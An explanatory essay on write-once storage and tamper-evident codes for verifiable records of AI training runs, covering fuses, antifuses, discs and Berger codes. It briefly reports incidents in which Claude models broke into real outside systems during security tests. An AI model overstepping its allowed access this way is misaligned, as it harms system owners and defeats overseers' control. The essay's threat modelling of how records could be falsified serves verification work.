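# Write-once storage for tamper-evident records of AI training runs: what it guarantees and what it does not

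## What a training record must prove, and against whom

Write-once storage is any medium whose contents nobody can change once they are written. Some media prevent changes physically, because a blown fuse in a chip, a punctured insulating layer or a mark burned into a disc cannot be undone. In others, a controller or a program rejects every later edit. An AI developer may have to show an auditor, a regulator or a foreign government what it trained, on how many chips and with what test results, and its records will persuade nobody if it could have rewritten them before handing them over. Write-once storage removes that reason for doubt, but it leaves others that are harder to address.

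A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model fits a body of data. Frontier runs, which produce the most capable general-purpose models, are very large. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a handful of developers who each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, with clusters that can exceed 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has a broader scope and considers any use of thousands of AI chips over several months.

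The records of such a run differ in kind. The dataset and the training code exist in versions, each a set of files, and so do the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training. Anyone can preserve these files exactly. Chip hours have to be measured by an instrument, and O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that a chip could meter, including clock cycles, energy and the volume of data that moves between chips. An evaluation score depends on which questions the testers asked, how they asked them, and which version of the model they tested. If a measurement is wrong, an exact record of it preserves the error.

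The prover is the party that ran the training and must show what it did, usually the developer or the data centre operator. The verifier is the party that checks. At present the verifier works largely from what the prover hands over. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own account of the dangers its models pose. The reviewers, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made their assessment in October 2026 using only the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or struck out any part of it. It struck out nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had no separate evidence to check the company's account against. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer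 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) likewise drew on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It said the public would not see everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most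 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. So even if nobody suspects Anthropic of altering anything, an outside reader must trust METR, and METR must trust, at least in part, that the files it saw are the ones Anthropic's systems produced at the time.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that the field needs far more concrete evidence before it turns to verification. She seems right about those claims, and write-once storage doesn't help with them because it preserves a vague claim without making it more precise. Claims about training runs are easier to verify. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and whether a run exceeded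 that threshold has a definite answer. Whether the threshold tracks danger is a separate question, as Baker and colleagues concede about technical rules in general.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Suppose a developer runs ten tests for dangerous abilities on a model, and the model shows a dangerous ability in two of them. The developer saves the result as a file containing only the character 2.

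A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal characters, which begin d4735e3a for this file and 6b86b273 for a file that contains 1 instead. Even the smallest change to a file produces a very different fingerprint. Some files must share a fingerprint, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but finding such a pair would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

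If the developer gives the verifier the full hash on the day of the test, it has committed to its result, which it can no longer change, without revealing it. When the developer reveals the file months later, the verifier hashes it and compares the two hashes, and a file with a 1 in it won't match. This toy version leaks the result because there are only eleven possibilities, so the verifier can hash the numbers 0 to 10 and see which one matches. In a real commitment, the developer therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and later reveals that number together with the file.

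A digital signature instead ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The holder uses the key to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value against the file. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could sign its own measurements. The chip generates the key pair, ideally inside a dedicated security module, and outsiders receive the public key before the chip measures anything. The chip then meters its activity and signs the readings with the secret key. A valid signature shows that the readings came from that device, but not that they are accurate, because a meter that someone has tampered with produces false readings with valid signatures.

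A signature also doesn't stop a developer from changing a record later. A developer that holds its own signing key can sign a 2 on Monday and a 1 on Tuesday, and both signatures will be valid. The verifier can detect the change if the hash of Monday's record is stored where the developer cannot replace it. The hash can be kept in the verifier's own files or on a write-once medium at the developer's premises, such as fuses or a disc.

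### Five questions about any record

The developer in the example could also have written 1 on Monday. The hash would then always match, even though the record was false from the start. An auditor therefore has several questions to answer about a training record, and answering one is almost no help in answering the others.

1. Is the entry true? Someone may have typed in a wrong score, or a meter may have undercounted.
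2. Is the record complete? Every entry may be accurate while a whole run, or an embarrassing evaluation, is missing.
3. Has anyone changed the record since? This is what write-once storage addresses most directly.
4. Is this the original medium? An unalterable disc proves little if the prover can burn a second one and present that.
5. Can the verifier still read it? Media decay, drives disappear from the market, and people lose decryption keys.

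Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into checking that the prover's reports are true and checking that they are complete. For uses of computing power that the prover declares, the verifier checks that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that the evaluation results are correct. For undeclared uses, the verifier must account for everything that known data centres did and establish that nobody is running a hidden one. A hidden data centre leaves no entry in any log, so no property of the log can reveal it. Much the same is true when a developer splits one run across several data centres or cloud providers and reports only some of them.

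Completeness can fail without bad intent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what the models did, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, staff assembling material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the company found nothing else as serious. The missing transcripts had existed all along, but the people and software choosing which ones to examine had left them out. Keeping every transcript on write-once discs would not have prevented that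 omission.

### Evidence, resistance and proof

Hardware security has three similar words for protection against tampering, and the differences between them matter here. The definitions below follow O'Gara and colleagues.

A tamper-evident device lets an inspector detect an alteration quickly and cheaply, but does not prevent it. A tamper-resistant device makes alteration too expensive for some, but not all, relevant attackers. A tamper-proof device puts alteration beyond the abilities and budget of every relevant attacker. Tamper evidence depends on an inspector actually examining the device, while tamper resistance and tamper-proofness depend on which attackers are considered. The same chip can therefore be tamper-proof against a start-up but only tamper-resistant against a state.

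O'Gara and colleagues also define tamper-respondent measures, such as a chip that erases its keys when someone opens the enclosure. Erasure keeps a signing key from being misused, but it is a poor way to protect a record, because an attacker who wanted to destroy the record could do so by triggering the erasure.

It is uncertain how well any of this works on AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice. Ansari (2026) sorts twenty hardware mechanisms by feasibility in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but begins by complaining that engineers had largely left such proposals unexamined. Part of the problem, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, is that much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs heavy cooling, which makes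 it awkward to seal in a protective case.

### Two adversaries

In security writing, an adversary is anyone who tries to defeat a mechanism. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that this can be an ordinary company avoiding a regulation. For write-once records, the most useful way to distinguish adversaries is by what they can access.

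One adversary has only software access. It may be an intruder on the network, a rogue administrator, or an AI agent that has got into systems it should not be in, as Claude did in the four incidents above. It can do whatever the computers permit, which may include deleting ordinary logs and using any signing key stored on them. It cannot physically open a machine or remove a disc. The developer and the auditor both want an accurate record to survive this adversary's attacks.

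The other adversary is the prover itself, which owns the hardware, controls all the software, and can open, swap or destroy any component in private, with as much time as it needs. Most commercial chip security is designed to protect the hardware's owner. According to CNAS, commercial versions of the relevant technologies typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues add that the equipment for imaging and altering finished chips is getting cheaper.

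The table applies the five questions to each adversary, for a record on a medium that is physically write-once.

| Question | Software access only | Owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Is the entry true? | Can supply false data before the writing | Can also falsify the meter |
| Is the record complete? | Can suppress an entry before the writing | Can also use machines that keep no log |
| Has anyone changed it? | Cannot restore a used bit to blank, but may be able to write on unused ones | May be able to alter the medium itself, at a cost |
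| Is this the original medium? | Cannot exchange it | Can exchange it, unless something ties the record to one object |
| Can the verifier still read it? | Can delete the keys or software that reading requires | Can destroy it |

Write-once storage gives strong protection against software attacks, at least once an honest entry is on the medium. To protect against the owner, it needs additional safeguards for every property in the table.

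### How hard the adversary will try

Adversaries differ not only in access but also in how much they will spend and how much they mind being discovered. CNAS distinguishes three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same scale. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care about being discovered. Budget and access vary independently. For example, a foreign intelligence service that breaks in over the network has a large budget but only software access, while a small cloud company owns its machines but may be unwilling to take risks.

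Tamper evidence is most useful in the covert setting, because a mark that an inspector will find deters an attacker who fears being found out. CNAS judged that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where occasional physical inspection is possible, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security. International proposals also mostly address the covert setting. Baker and colleagues count a method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal their violations.

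An openly adversarial owner can smash the disc. No storage medium can prevent that, so the verification rules have to address it. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Smashing the disc would then count against the owner, provided the verifier knew the disc existed.

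## How a bit is written so that it cannot be unwritten

A punched card is about the simplest write-once medium. A clerk can punch a hole wherever the card is intact but cannot put the paper back. Fuses, discs and glass plates work on the same principle at a much smaller scale. A strong pulse of current, voltage, heat or light permanently changes the material, and a weaker one later detects the change. How far a verifier can trust such a medium depends largely on what someone would have to rebuild to make a written spot look blank.

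### Links that break

A programmable read-only memory, or PROM, is a chip that leaves the factory blank so that the customer can fill it once. In the early PROM that Shirriff (2019) examined in *Looking inside a 1970s PROM chip that stores data in microscopic fuses*, each bit is a tiny strip of nichrome, a nickel-chromium alloy whose high resistance makes it heat up quickly. An intact strip reads as 1, so a new chip is full of 1s, and the user melts a strip to write each 0. This leaves a gap roughly 700 nanometres wide that is visible under an ordinary microscope, according to the survey of chipmakers' designs in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025).

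To restore the bit, somebody would have to bridge that gap with metal inside a finished chip. In some nichrome chips the gap closed by itself, which engineers called growback. Microelectronics Engineering Corporation's *Rad Hard PROM Design Study* (1981), a report to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how fine branches of metal grew across the gap under the electric field until the fuse conducted again. Fuses were most prone to growback when the user had blown them with slow, weak pulses, which left some alloy in the gap.

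The study cites a remedy in which the user ran the chip at its maximum temperature and supply voltage after programming, then tested it again. Chips treated this way gave no significant long-term trouble. Four manufacturers, including Motorola and Fairchild, therefore kept nichrome. Others changed to a titanium-tungsten alloy or to polysilicon (silicon made up of many small crystals), neither of which grew back.

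A record on nichrome fuses could thus change without anyone touching it, which might make an honest prover look guilty. Smith (2015), in the mailing-list post *21MX proms (per request)*, reports that a regrown fuse contains narrow tendrils that distinguish it from a fuse that was never blown, so an examiner who opens the chip and looks at it under a microscope could recover the original bits.

Laser-cut fuses are strips in the top metal layer of a chip, which the factory cuts with a laser beam. Iyer (2008) lists their drawbacks in *Beyond Scaling*, a talk on IBM's chip technology. The beam needs exact alignment. *Product specific sub-micron E-fuse reliability and design qualification* (2003) explains that the fuses also need space around them, so that a stray beam doesn't cut a neighbour, and usually a cavity to catch the debris. Even so, Iyer said that a very large chip had up to 32,000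 fuses, which store about 4 kilobytes.

The worst drawback of laser-cut fuses for a training record is that the factory must cut them before it packages the chip, while the laser can still reach the bare surface. A data centre can add nothing afterwards, so the fuses can hold a permanent serial number but no evidence of anything the chip later does.

### Silicide fuses

*Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, 2002) describes a fuse that a chip's own circuits can blow, even after packaging. The fuse is a strip of polysilicon, 1.2 micrometres long in the best version, under a thin layer of silicide, a compound of silicon and a metal (cobalt in most of the experiments). Silicide conducts far better than polysilicon, so it carries most of the current, and an intact fuse has a resistance of about 120 ohms.

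To program the fuse, a transistor sends a current of up to 10 milliamps through it for 200 microseconds. The strip heats to an estimated 850°C, and the current carries cobalt atoms from the negative end towards the positive end, an effect called electromigration. The current continues even as the silicide thins, because polysilicon conducts well at that temperature, so the cobalt keeps moving until almost none remains near the negative end. Then the transistor switches off, the polysilicon cools, and the resistance settles at several million ohms.

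A stronger pulse tears the strip apart within 5 microseconds. The researchers preferred the gentler method because other ways of raising the resistance, including rupture by heat, gave inconsistent results and were unstable under repeated heating and cooling.

Restoring the blank bit would mean returning the cobalt to where it came from. Reading the fuse cannot do this by accident. At 3.3 volts, a fuse of three million ohms passes about one microamp, roughly a ten-thousandth of the programming current, and Kothandaraman and colleagues give this low current as the reason programming does not reverse. The same resistance would obstruct a deliberate attempt to drive the cobalt back, although they do not report trying it.

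The resistance of some silicide fuses changes much less when they blow. Zonenberg and colleagues cite a published design in which it rises from 150 ohms to over 3,000, about twentyfold. The reading circuit can still distinguish the two states, but its margin is smaller, and a fuse that has only partly blown is easier to misread.

The best evidence on lifetime comes from *Characterization and qualification of deep-submicron OTP poly-fuse memory* (Belova, Allman and Tibbitts, 2013). None of the 3.9 million programmed silicide fuses it tested failed after up to 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks, at 125°C or 150°C. The true failure rate under those conditions is therefore very probably below one in a million. Heat speeds up ageing, so the test represents a much longer time at normal temperatures, but converting it to years requires assumptions about what causes the ageing. *A Commercial Field-Programmable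 Dense eFUSE Array Memory with 99.999% Sense Yield* (Uhlmann, Aipperspach and colleagues, 2008) reports how reliably fuses can be read. If the percentage in its title counts single fuses, the circuit misreads one in 100,000, which is why designers add spare bits for error correction.

These fuses are also quick to write. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) describes an IBM array of about 4,000 fuses, each of which takes 20 microseconds to program. The array can hold sixteen SHA-256 hashes, and the chip could write each hash in about 5 milliseconds even if it programmed one fuse at a time. Electrically blown fuses soon spread to ordinary processors. Gibb (2015) reports in *A Look at Metal eFuses* finding them in an Intel processor from around 2009.

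### Antifuses

An antifuse starts as an insulator and becomes a conductor. Early designs placed a thin insulating film between two layers of a chip's wiring, which required extra manufacturing steps. Most modern ones use the gate dielectric, the insulating layer that every transistor already contains. This layer can be as thin as one nanometre, or a few atoms, and a voltage somewhat above the normal supply will rupture it, typically 6 to 10.5 volts according to Zonenberg and colleagues.

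Their example is the RP2350, a small, cheap processor that Raspberry Pi sells for use in other devices. Each of its antifuse cells is a single modified transistor. In an ordinary transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate opens a conducting channel between two contacts. The antifuse cell has only one of these contacts, which leads to an output wire. The gate overhangs the silicon where the second contact would be, with only a very thin insulator between them.

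1. *Blank.* The reading circuit holds the output wire weakly at a low voltage and raises the gate to its normal working voltage. The channel opens, but at the far end it meets intact insulation. No current flows, the wire stays low, and the cell reads as 0.
2. *Programming.* The chip raises the gate to a high voltage and ties the output wire firmly to ground. The channel is now grounded too, so the full voltage lies across the insulation. The thin part ruptures within about a tenth of a millisecond, while the thicker insulation over the rest of the channel survives.
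3. *Programmed.* The reading circuit does exactly what it did before. This time current passes from the gate through the hole, along the channel and out to the wire. The wire's voltage rises, and the cell reads as 1.

To turn that 1 back into a 0, someone would have to repair a hole in a layer a few atoms thick, underneath the chip's wiring, and leave the transistor working. Even seeing the hole directly takes a transmission electron microscope. Zonenberg and colleagues found an indirect way to read antifuse bits from a chip. Their method can expose secret keys, but it does not alter a record.

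The RP2350's array has 4,096 rows of 24 bits, or 98,304 bits. In normal use, 16 bits of each row hold data and the other 8 allow the chip to correct errors, which leaves 8 kilobytes for data. That is enough for at most 256 SHA-256 hashes, and fewer in practice because the chip also keeps factory data, keys and security settings there.

Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) gives two conflicting descriptions of the same memory. It says that "an irreversible physical process" turns a zero into a one, but it also reproduces a passage from the chip's datasheet saying that antifuse cells hold data as a charge, much as flash memory does. The difference matters because stored charge, unlike a hole in an insulator, can leak away. The second description is probably a mistake, since Zonenberg and colleagues identify the cell as a commercial Synopsys design that works by rupturing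 the insulator.

There is less published evidence on how long antifuses last. Zonenberg and colleagues report neither a lifetime nor an error rate. Hernan (2014), in *PPBI for OTP FPGAs*, the final report of a European Space Agency working group, refers to inherent reliability weaknesses in antifuses from one manufacturing process and sets out to show that antifuses from another process don't have them. Results for one kind of antifuse therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

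### Erasable memory sold as write-once

An EPROM, or erasable PROM, stores data as charge. Each cell traps electrons on a piece of conductor surrounded by insulation. Ultraviolet light gives the electrons enough energy to escape, and an EPROM normally has a quartz window above the chip to let the light in. The one-time-programmable version is the same chip in a cheaper, opaque package, so nothing in the silicon makes its data permanent. Anyone who gets ultraviolet light to the chip can erase every cell at once and write a new record.

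Hartel, Abelmann and Khatib (2008), in *Towards Tamper-evident Storage on Patterned Media*, state that the only way to return a written PROM bit to blank is to expose the whole module to ultraviolet light. This is true of an OTP EPROM, but ultraviolet light cannot restore the melted nichrome strip in a fuse PROM. A verifier who is offered a "PROM" therefore needs to know which type it is. Any evidence of tampering with an OTP EPROM would be on the package, not in the bits.

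The label "OTP" (one-time programmable) does not guarantee that a bit is physically impossible to erase. Microchip's *Description* of one of its memory controllers describes bits that start at 0 and that the user can program only once. Microchip's *User-OTP Write Protect*, for another product, uses the term for a page of flash memory that the normal erase commands do not erase. Flash is physically erasable, so the controller provides that page's protection.

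### Discs and glass

A recordable CD or DVD contains a layer of organic dye next to a reflective layer, and most recordable Blu-ray discs use an inorganic film instead of the dye. The drive's laser heats a spot until the dye decomposes or the film changes its structure, which changes how the spot reflects light. A weaker beam reads the pattern. To make a written spot blank again, somebody would have to rebuild the original dye or film inside a sealed disc.

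Discs hold far more than fuses. A CD-R holds about 700 megabytes, a single-layer DVD-R 4.7 gigabytes, and a recordable Blu-ray disc between 25 and 128 gigabytes. At the basic Blu-ray speed of 4.5 megabytes a second, writing 25 gigabytes takes about an hour and a half. Discs have enough room for logs and evaluation results, but not for everything a training run produces. One checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would fill eighty 25-gigabyte discs. Hartel and colleagues rate the integrity of optical storage highly, but find large collections of discs cumbersome and the robots that handle them expensive.

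A disc's lifetime depends on its materials and how it is stored. Estimates run from a few years for poor dye discs in bad conditions to a century or more for the best ones. Small read errors are normal even on a new disc, and the drive corrects them with redundant data until there are too many.

Some file systems let the user save a revised file under its old name on a write-once disc, which could mislead an auditor. The drive writes the new version to a blank area and the disc's index points to it, so a computer shows only the revision. The old version is still on the disc, but the auditor has to look for it.

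For longer storage, Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to alter tiny spots in many layers inside a glass plate. In 2019 the company stored the film *Superman*, about 76 gigabytes, on a plate 75 millimetres square and 2 millimetres thick, and its later prototypes hold terabytes. The German company Cerabyte instead uses a laser to make holes in a thin ceramic coating on glass. Erasing a spot would mean re-forming the glass there or, in Cerabyte's case, filling a microscopic hole to match the surrounding coating. Both developers project lifetimes of thousands of years, but these hardly matter for an audit within a decade or two, which depends more on whether anyone still has a machine that can read the plate.

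### Magnetic dots that heat makes permanent

Magnetic storage is ordinarily rewritable, but Hartel and colleagues proposed a way to make chosen parts of it permanent. Their medium is a grid of separate magnetic dots. Each dot is a stack of cobalt and platinum layers, each no more than a nanometre thick, and the boundaries between the layers force the dot's magnetisation to point up or down. A device can switch this direction repeatedly. But if it heats the dot enough, the layers mix, the magnetisation turns to lie in the plane of the disc, and the dot can no longer hold an ordinary bit.

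The researchers tested samples of the layered film at six temperatures. The magnetization's tendency to point up or down was unchanged up to 500°C and fell sharply above 600°C. X-ray measurements of a sample heated to 700°C showed that the layers were gone. The heat also produced a new crystal structure. The researchers checked whether this structure might restore the original magnetic direction and found that its preferred magnetic axis was tilted.

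To rebuild a single dot, an attacker would have to clear away the debris and deposit several new layers in a space less than a micrometre across. Hartel and colleagues thought that even a skilled operator would find this difficult, and that an examiner could probably tell a rebuilt dot from an original.

The rest was a design for a device that nobody had built. Laboratories had made dots 150 nanometres apart, and the researchers expected to reach 100 nanometres, which would give 10 gigabits per square centimetre. They had not measured how long it takes to heat one dot, how quickly the heating tip wears out or whether the heat damages neighbouring dots. Checking whether a dot has been heated takes at least five times as long as an ordinary magnetic read. For these reasons the design heats only a hash of each stretch of data and leaves the data in normal magnetic form.

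The table compares the media. Its figures for capacity and speed describe particular products or experiments and are not limits of the technology.

| Medium | What would restore a blank bit | Capacity | Writing speed | Lifetime and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-cut fuse | Rejoining a cut metal strip | Up to about 4 kB on a large chip | Factory only | Depends on clean cutting |
| Nichrome fuse | Bridging a gap of about 700 nm | About 1 kilobit in an early chip | Needs a fast, strong pulse | Some fuses grew back |
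| Silicide fuse | Moving the metal back along the strip | About 4 kilobits in one IBM array | 20 to 200 microseconds per bit | No failures among 3.9 million in up to 2,000 hours of heat |
| Gate-dielectric antifuse | Mending a hole in a layer a few atoms thick | 8 kB in the RP2350, with error correction | About 100 microseconds or less per bit | No figure for the RP2350's cells |
| OTP EPROM | Ultraviolet light, which blanks the whole chip | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | About 100 microseconds per byte | Ten years or more, as charge leaks slowly |
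| Optical disc | Rebuilding dye or film inside the disc | 700 MB to 128 GB | 4.5 MB per second at basic Blu-ray speed | Years to a century; routine errors, which the drive corrects |
| Heated magnetic dots | Rebuilding layers under 1 nm thick | 10 gigabits per square centimetre, projected | Not measured | Not measured |
| Glass or ceramic | Re-forming glass or refilling a hole | Gigabytes to terabytes per glass plate | Slower than a hard disk | Thousands of years, projected |

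### What remains possible after writing

Apart from growback and OTP EPROM, all of these media guarantee that a written bit does not return to blank. The guarantee does not cover bits that are still blank, which almost every record contains.

Suppose a developer's model showed a dangerous ability in two of ten tests, and the developer stored the result as the single character 2. Computers commonly encode that character as 00110010, and the character 1 as 00110001. On antifuse memory, where writing turns a 0 into a 1, the developer cannot change the 2 into a 1, because the seventh bit would have to go back to 0. It could change the 2 into a 3, 6 or 7, but would have no reason to. On a nichrome PROM, writing melts a fuse and turns a 1 into a 0. The character 0 is 00110000, so the developer can melt one more fuse and make the record falsely show no dangerous results, without returning any written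 bit to blank.

A hash is much harder to abuse in this way. About half of its 256 bits are 1s. To pass off a different file on antifuse memory, the developer would need one whose hash also has 1s in all of those roughly 128 places. Each file it tried would have about one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of meeting that condition. The developer could still spoil the hash by adding 1s at random, or write a second hash in an empty row and claim that the first was a mistake.

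Error correction offers some accidental protection against later writes. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, which covers an open-source security chip, warns against writing to the same word twice, because the second write can leave the data inconsistent with its error-correcting bits. Codes designed to expose later writes can do so much more reliably. But designers sometimes want to add bits later. According to documentation from Embassy, an open-source software project for small devices, the RP2350 stores three copies of certain lock settings and uses the majority value, so that software can set different bits at different times.

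Those locks are another way to protect blank bits. Raspberry Pi describes a hard lock that permanently blocks writes to a 128-byte page. A verifier could require the prover to lock each page as soon as it is full. Blank cells on a locked page would still be physically writable, so this protection depends on the chip's circuits working as designed, as well as on the antifuses.

The guarantee also does not prevent destruction. While preparing one RP2350 for the microscope, Zonenberg and colleagues accidentally turned every antifuse in the array into a 1, which destroyed the data without returning any bit to blank. An optical drive can make a written area unreadable by burning over it. On the magnetic medium that Hartel and colleagues proposed, a bulk eraser would remove all the ordinary data but leave the heated hashes, so an inspector could tell that a record had existed but not what it contained.

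## Codes that reveal later writing on one-way memory

On memory whose bits change in only one direction, a developer can still write on the blank bits to alter an entry, spoil it or add a new one. No choice of material prevents this, because a medium must have blank bits to take a first entry. A suitable code makes these changes visible to anyone who reads the memory, because every alteration leaves a pattern that the agreed format doesn't allow.

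*Tamper-Evident, History-Independent, Subliminal-Free Data Structures on PROM Storage* (Molnar, Kohno and colleagues, 2006) describes such a scheme for electronic voting machines. It is meant to prevent both people and the machine's own software from secretly adding or deleting votes after the polls close.

### A small recorder inside a large machine

The design splits the voting machine into three parts. The main program deals with the voter and produces a completed ballot. The vote storage module, a small, isolated piece of code, is the only part that can write to permanent memory. The memory is a removable PROM chip.

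When the polls open, the main program sends the module the command Initialize. It then sends each ballot with the command Insert, and the module writes the ballot to the chip. In the evening, the command Finalize makes the module write a closing entry, which rules out further votes. Officials carry the chip to election headquarters and count the ballots on it.

This leaves inspectors with much less code to check. To rule out secret changes to ballots already cast, they only have to verify the module, because the main program cannot make such changes even if it is buggy or malicious.

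The design rests on several assumptions:

- The main program can reach writable memory only through the module.
- It remembers nothing from one voter to the next and receives no information back from the chip.
- The ballot it hands over is what the voter chose. Molnar and colleagues leave this to other checks, such as a paper record that the voter inspects.
- Somebody else protects the polling place and the hardware.

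In a data centre, the training software would take the place of the main program, and a small recorder would take the place of the module. The design carries over well against an intruder who has only software access. The last two assumptions are hard to meet when the prover owns the hardware, because a training entry may be false when it reaches the recorder, and the people guarding the recorder work for the prover. The code also can't help if someone swaps the whole chip. Bethencourt, Boneh and Waters (2007) addressed that threat with a new kind of digital signature that needs no special hardware.

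### Two bits for one

Molnar and colleagues describe a PROM that starts full of 1s. Writing turns a 1 into a 0, as on a nichrome chip. They store data in a Manchester code, which turns each 0 into 01 and each 1 into 10, so the data 101 becomes 10 01 10.

An attacker who gains access to the chip later can only clear 1s, and this word has three. Clearing the first gives 000110, the second 100010, and the third 100100. Each result contains the pair 00, which encodes neither 0 nor 1. Clearing two or three of the 1s produces more such pairs. To change a stored 1 into a stored 0, the attacker would have to turn 10 into 01, which requires changing the second bit from 0 back to 1.

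| Pair on the chip | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 11 | Blank |
| 10 | A stored 1 |
| 01 | A stored 0 |
| 00 | Spoiled |

On antifuse memory, the same code works with 00 as the blank pair and 11 as the spoiled one.

The developer in the earlier example, who turned a 2 into a 0 by melting one more fuse, could not do so here. In pairs, the character 2 is 01 01 10 10 01 01 10 01. To make it a 0, the developer would have to change the seventh pair from 10 to 01, but can only turn it into 00, which an auditor would notice.

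This takes twice as much memory. Molnar and colleagues also have a shorter code, which needs only n + ⌈log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1)⌉ bits for n bits of data (the brackets mean "round up"). As Moran, Naor and Segev (2007) explain in *Deterministic History-Independent Strategies for Storing Information on Write-Once Memories*, the recorder writes the data unchanged and then adds the number of 0s they contain, in binary.

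In the earlier example of antifuse memory, the data 101 contain one 0, so the recorder adds the count 01 and the full entry is 10101. If an attacker changes the middle 0 of the data to a 1, the data become 111, which contain no 0s. The count should now be 00, but it is 01, and nobody can clear that 1. Writing on the count can only change it to 11, or three, which is further from the correct count. Any later writing on the data lowers the number of 0s, and any later writing on the count raises the number stored there, so the two can never match again. On memory whose bits change only from 1 to 0, later writing raises the number of 0s in the data and lowers the stored count, so the two still cannot match. Engineers call this a Berger code, after its inventor.

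A record of n bits can contain anywhere from 0 to n zeros, so the count of zeros has n + 1 possible values. For a 256-bit hash that makes 257 values, one more than 8 bits can represent, so the count takes 9 bits and the whole entry takes 265. The Manchester code needs 512 bits for the same hash. The saving grows with the length of the record. On a chip of about 4.2 million bits, a 22-bit count is enough to cover all the other bits.

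### Closing the record

Neither code prevents additions by itself. A blank pair can still become a valid 10 or 01, so a corrupt official could add well-formed votes after the polls close, and a developer could add a favorable test result months after the test.

When the main program sends Finalize, the module calculates a checksum of the whole chip, including blank areas, and writes it in Manchester form as the closing entry. If anyone adds an entry later, the chip's contents no longer match the checksum, and the Manchester code prevents anyone from changing the checksum to match.

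How well this works depends on the checksum. An attacker might find an addition that leaves a weak checksum unchanged. Finding one is infeasible if the checksum is a cryptographic hash, and impossible if it is a count of 0s, because every further write changes the count. Moran and colleagues seal their memory with such a count. Their method needs no secret key and assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power. This makes it attractive for a record that might be challenged in a dispute between states, where neither side would trust the other with a key.

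The closing entry needs a fixed place on the chip, and the auditor has to treat a chip with no closing entry as still open. Until the record is closed, anyone who can write to the chip can add to it. A voting machine closes its record once, at the end of a day's polling, but a frontier training run goes on for months. A recorder could limit the exposure by closing the record in short stretches, such as one day's entries, each with its own count.

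Commercial chips tend to close memory with a lock instead, as the RP2350 does with its pages. The *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that publishes open chip designs, includes a lock command, after which the locked section accepts no further writes. In the security chip that OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes, once the manufacturer has filled and locked a secret section of memory, that section has a non-zero digest, a value computed from its contents. A chip can use both a lock and a code. The lock stops later writes, which a code cannot do, but anyone with an accurate reading of the bits can check a closing count without trusting the lock.

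### One bit per event

Molnar and colleagues could record most ballots with a unary counter instead of storing them as text. For each candidate, the module sets aside a row of blank bits and clears one for each vote, so 17 votes leave 17 cleared bits. An ordinary binary counter won't work on one-way memory, because going from 1 to 2 means changing 01 to 10, which requires the last bit to return to its old value.

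The scheme's storage estimate is based on the November 2004 ballot of a real precinct in Alameda County, California. The ballot had nine races with 31 candidates in total, plus 20 yes-or-no measures, so it needs 71 counters, one per candidate and two per measure. A machine was estimated to serve about 100 voters in a day, which was tripled to 300 for safety. The counters then take 71 × 300 bits, or about 2.6 kilobytes.

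Write-in names take more room, at 68 bytes for each different name. Even with 50 different names in every race, the election fit on one or two four-megabit chips, depending on the layout, at $2.75 each. Molnar and colleagues put the cost at under five cents a voter, compared with 10 to 30 cents for a machine-scanned paper ballot. Their figure covers only the memory, not the work of building the module and verifying its code. They acknowledge that the chip they priced, an OTP EPROM, depends on its opaque package for its permanence.

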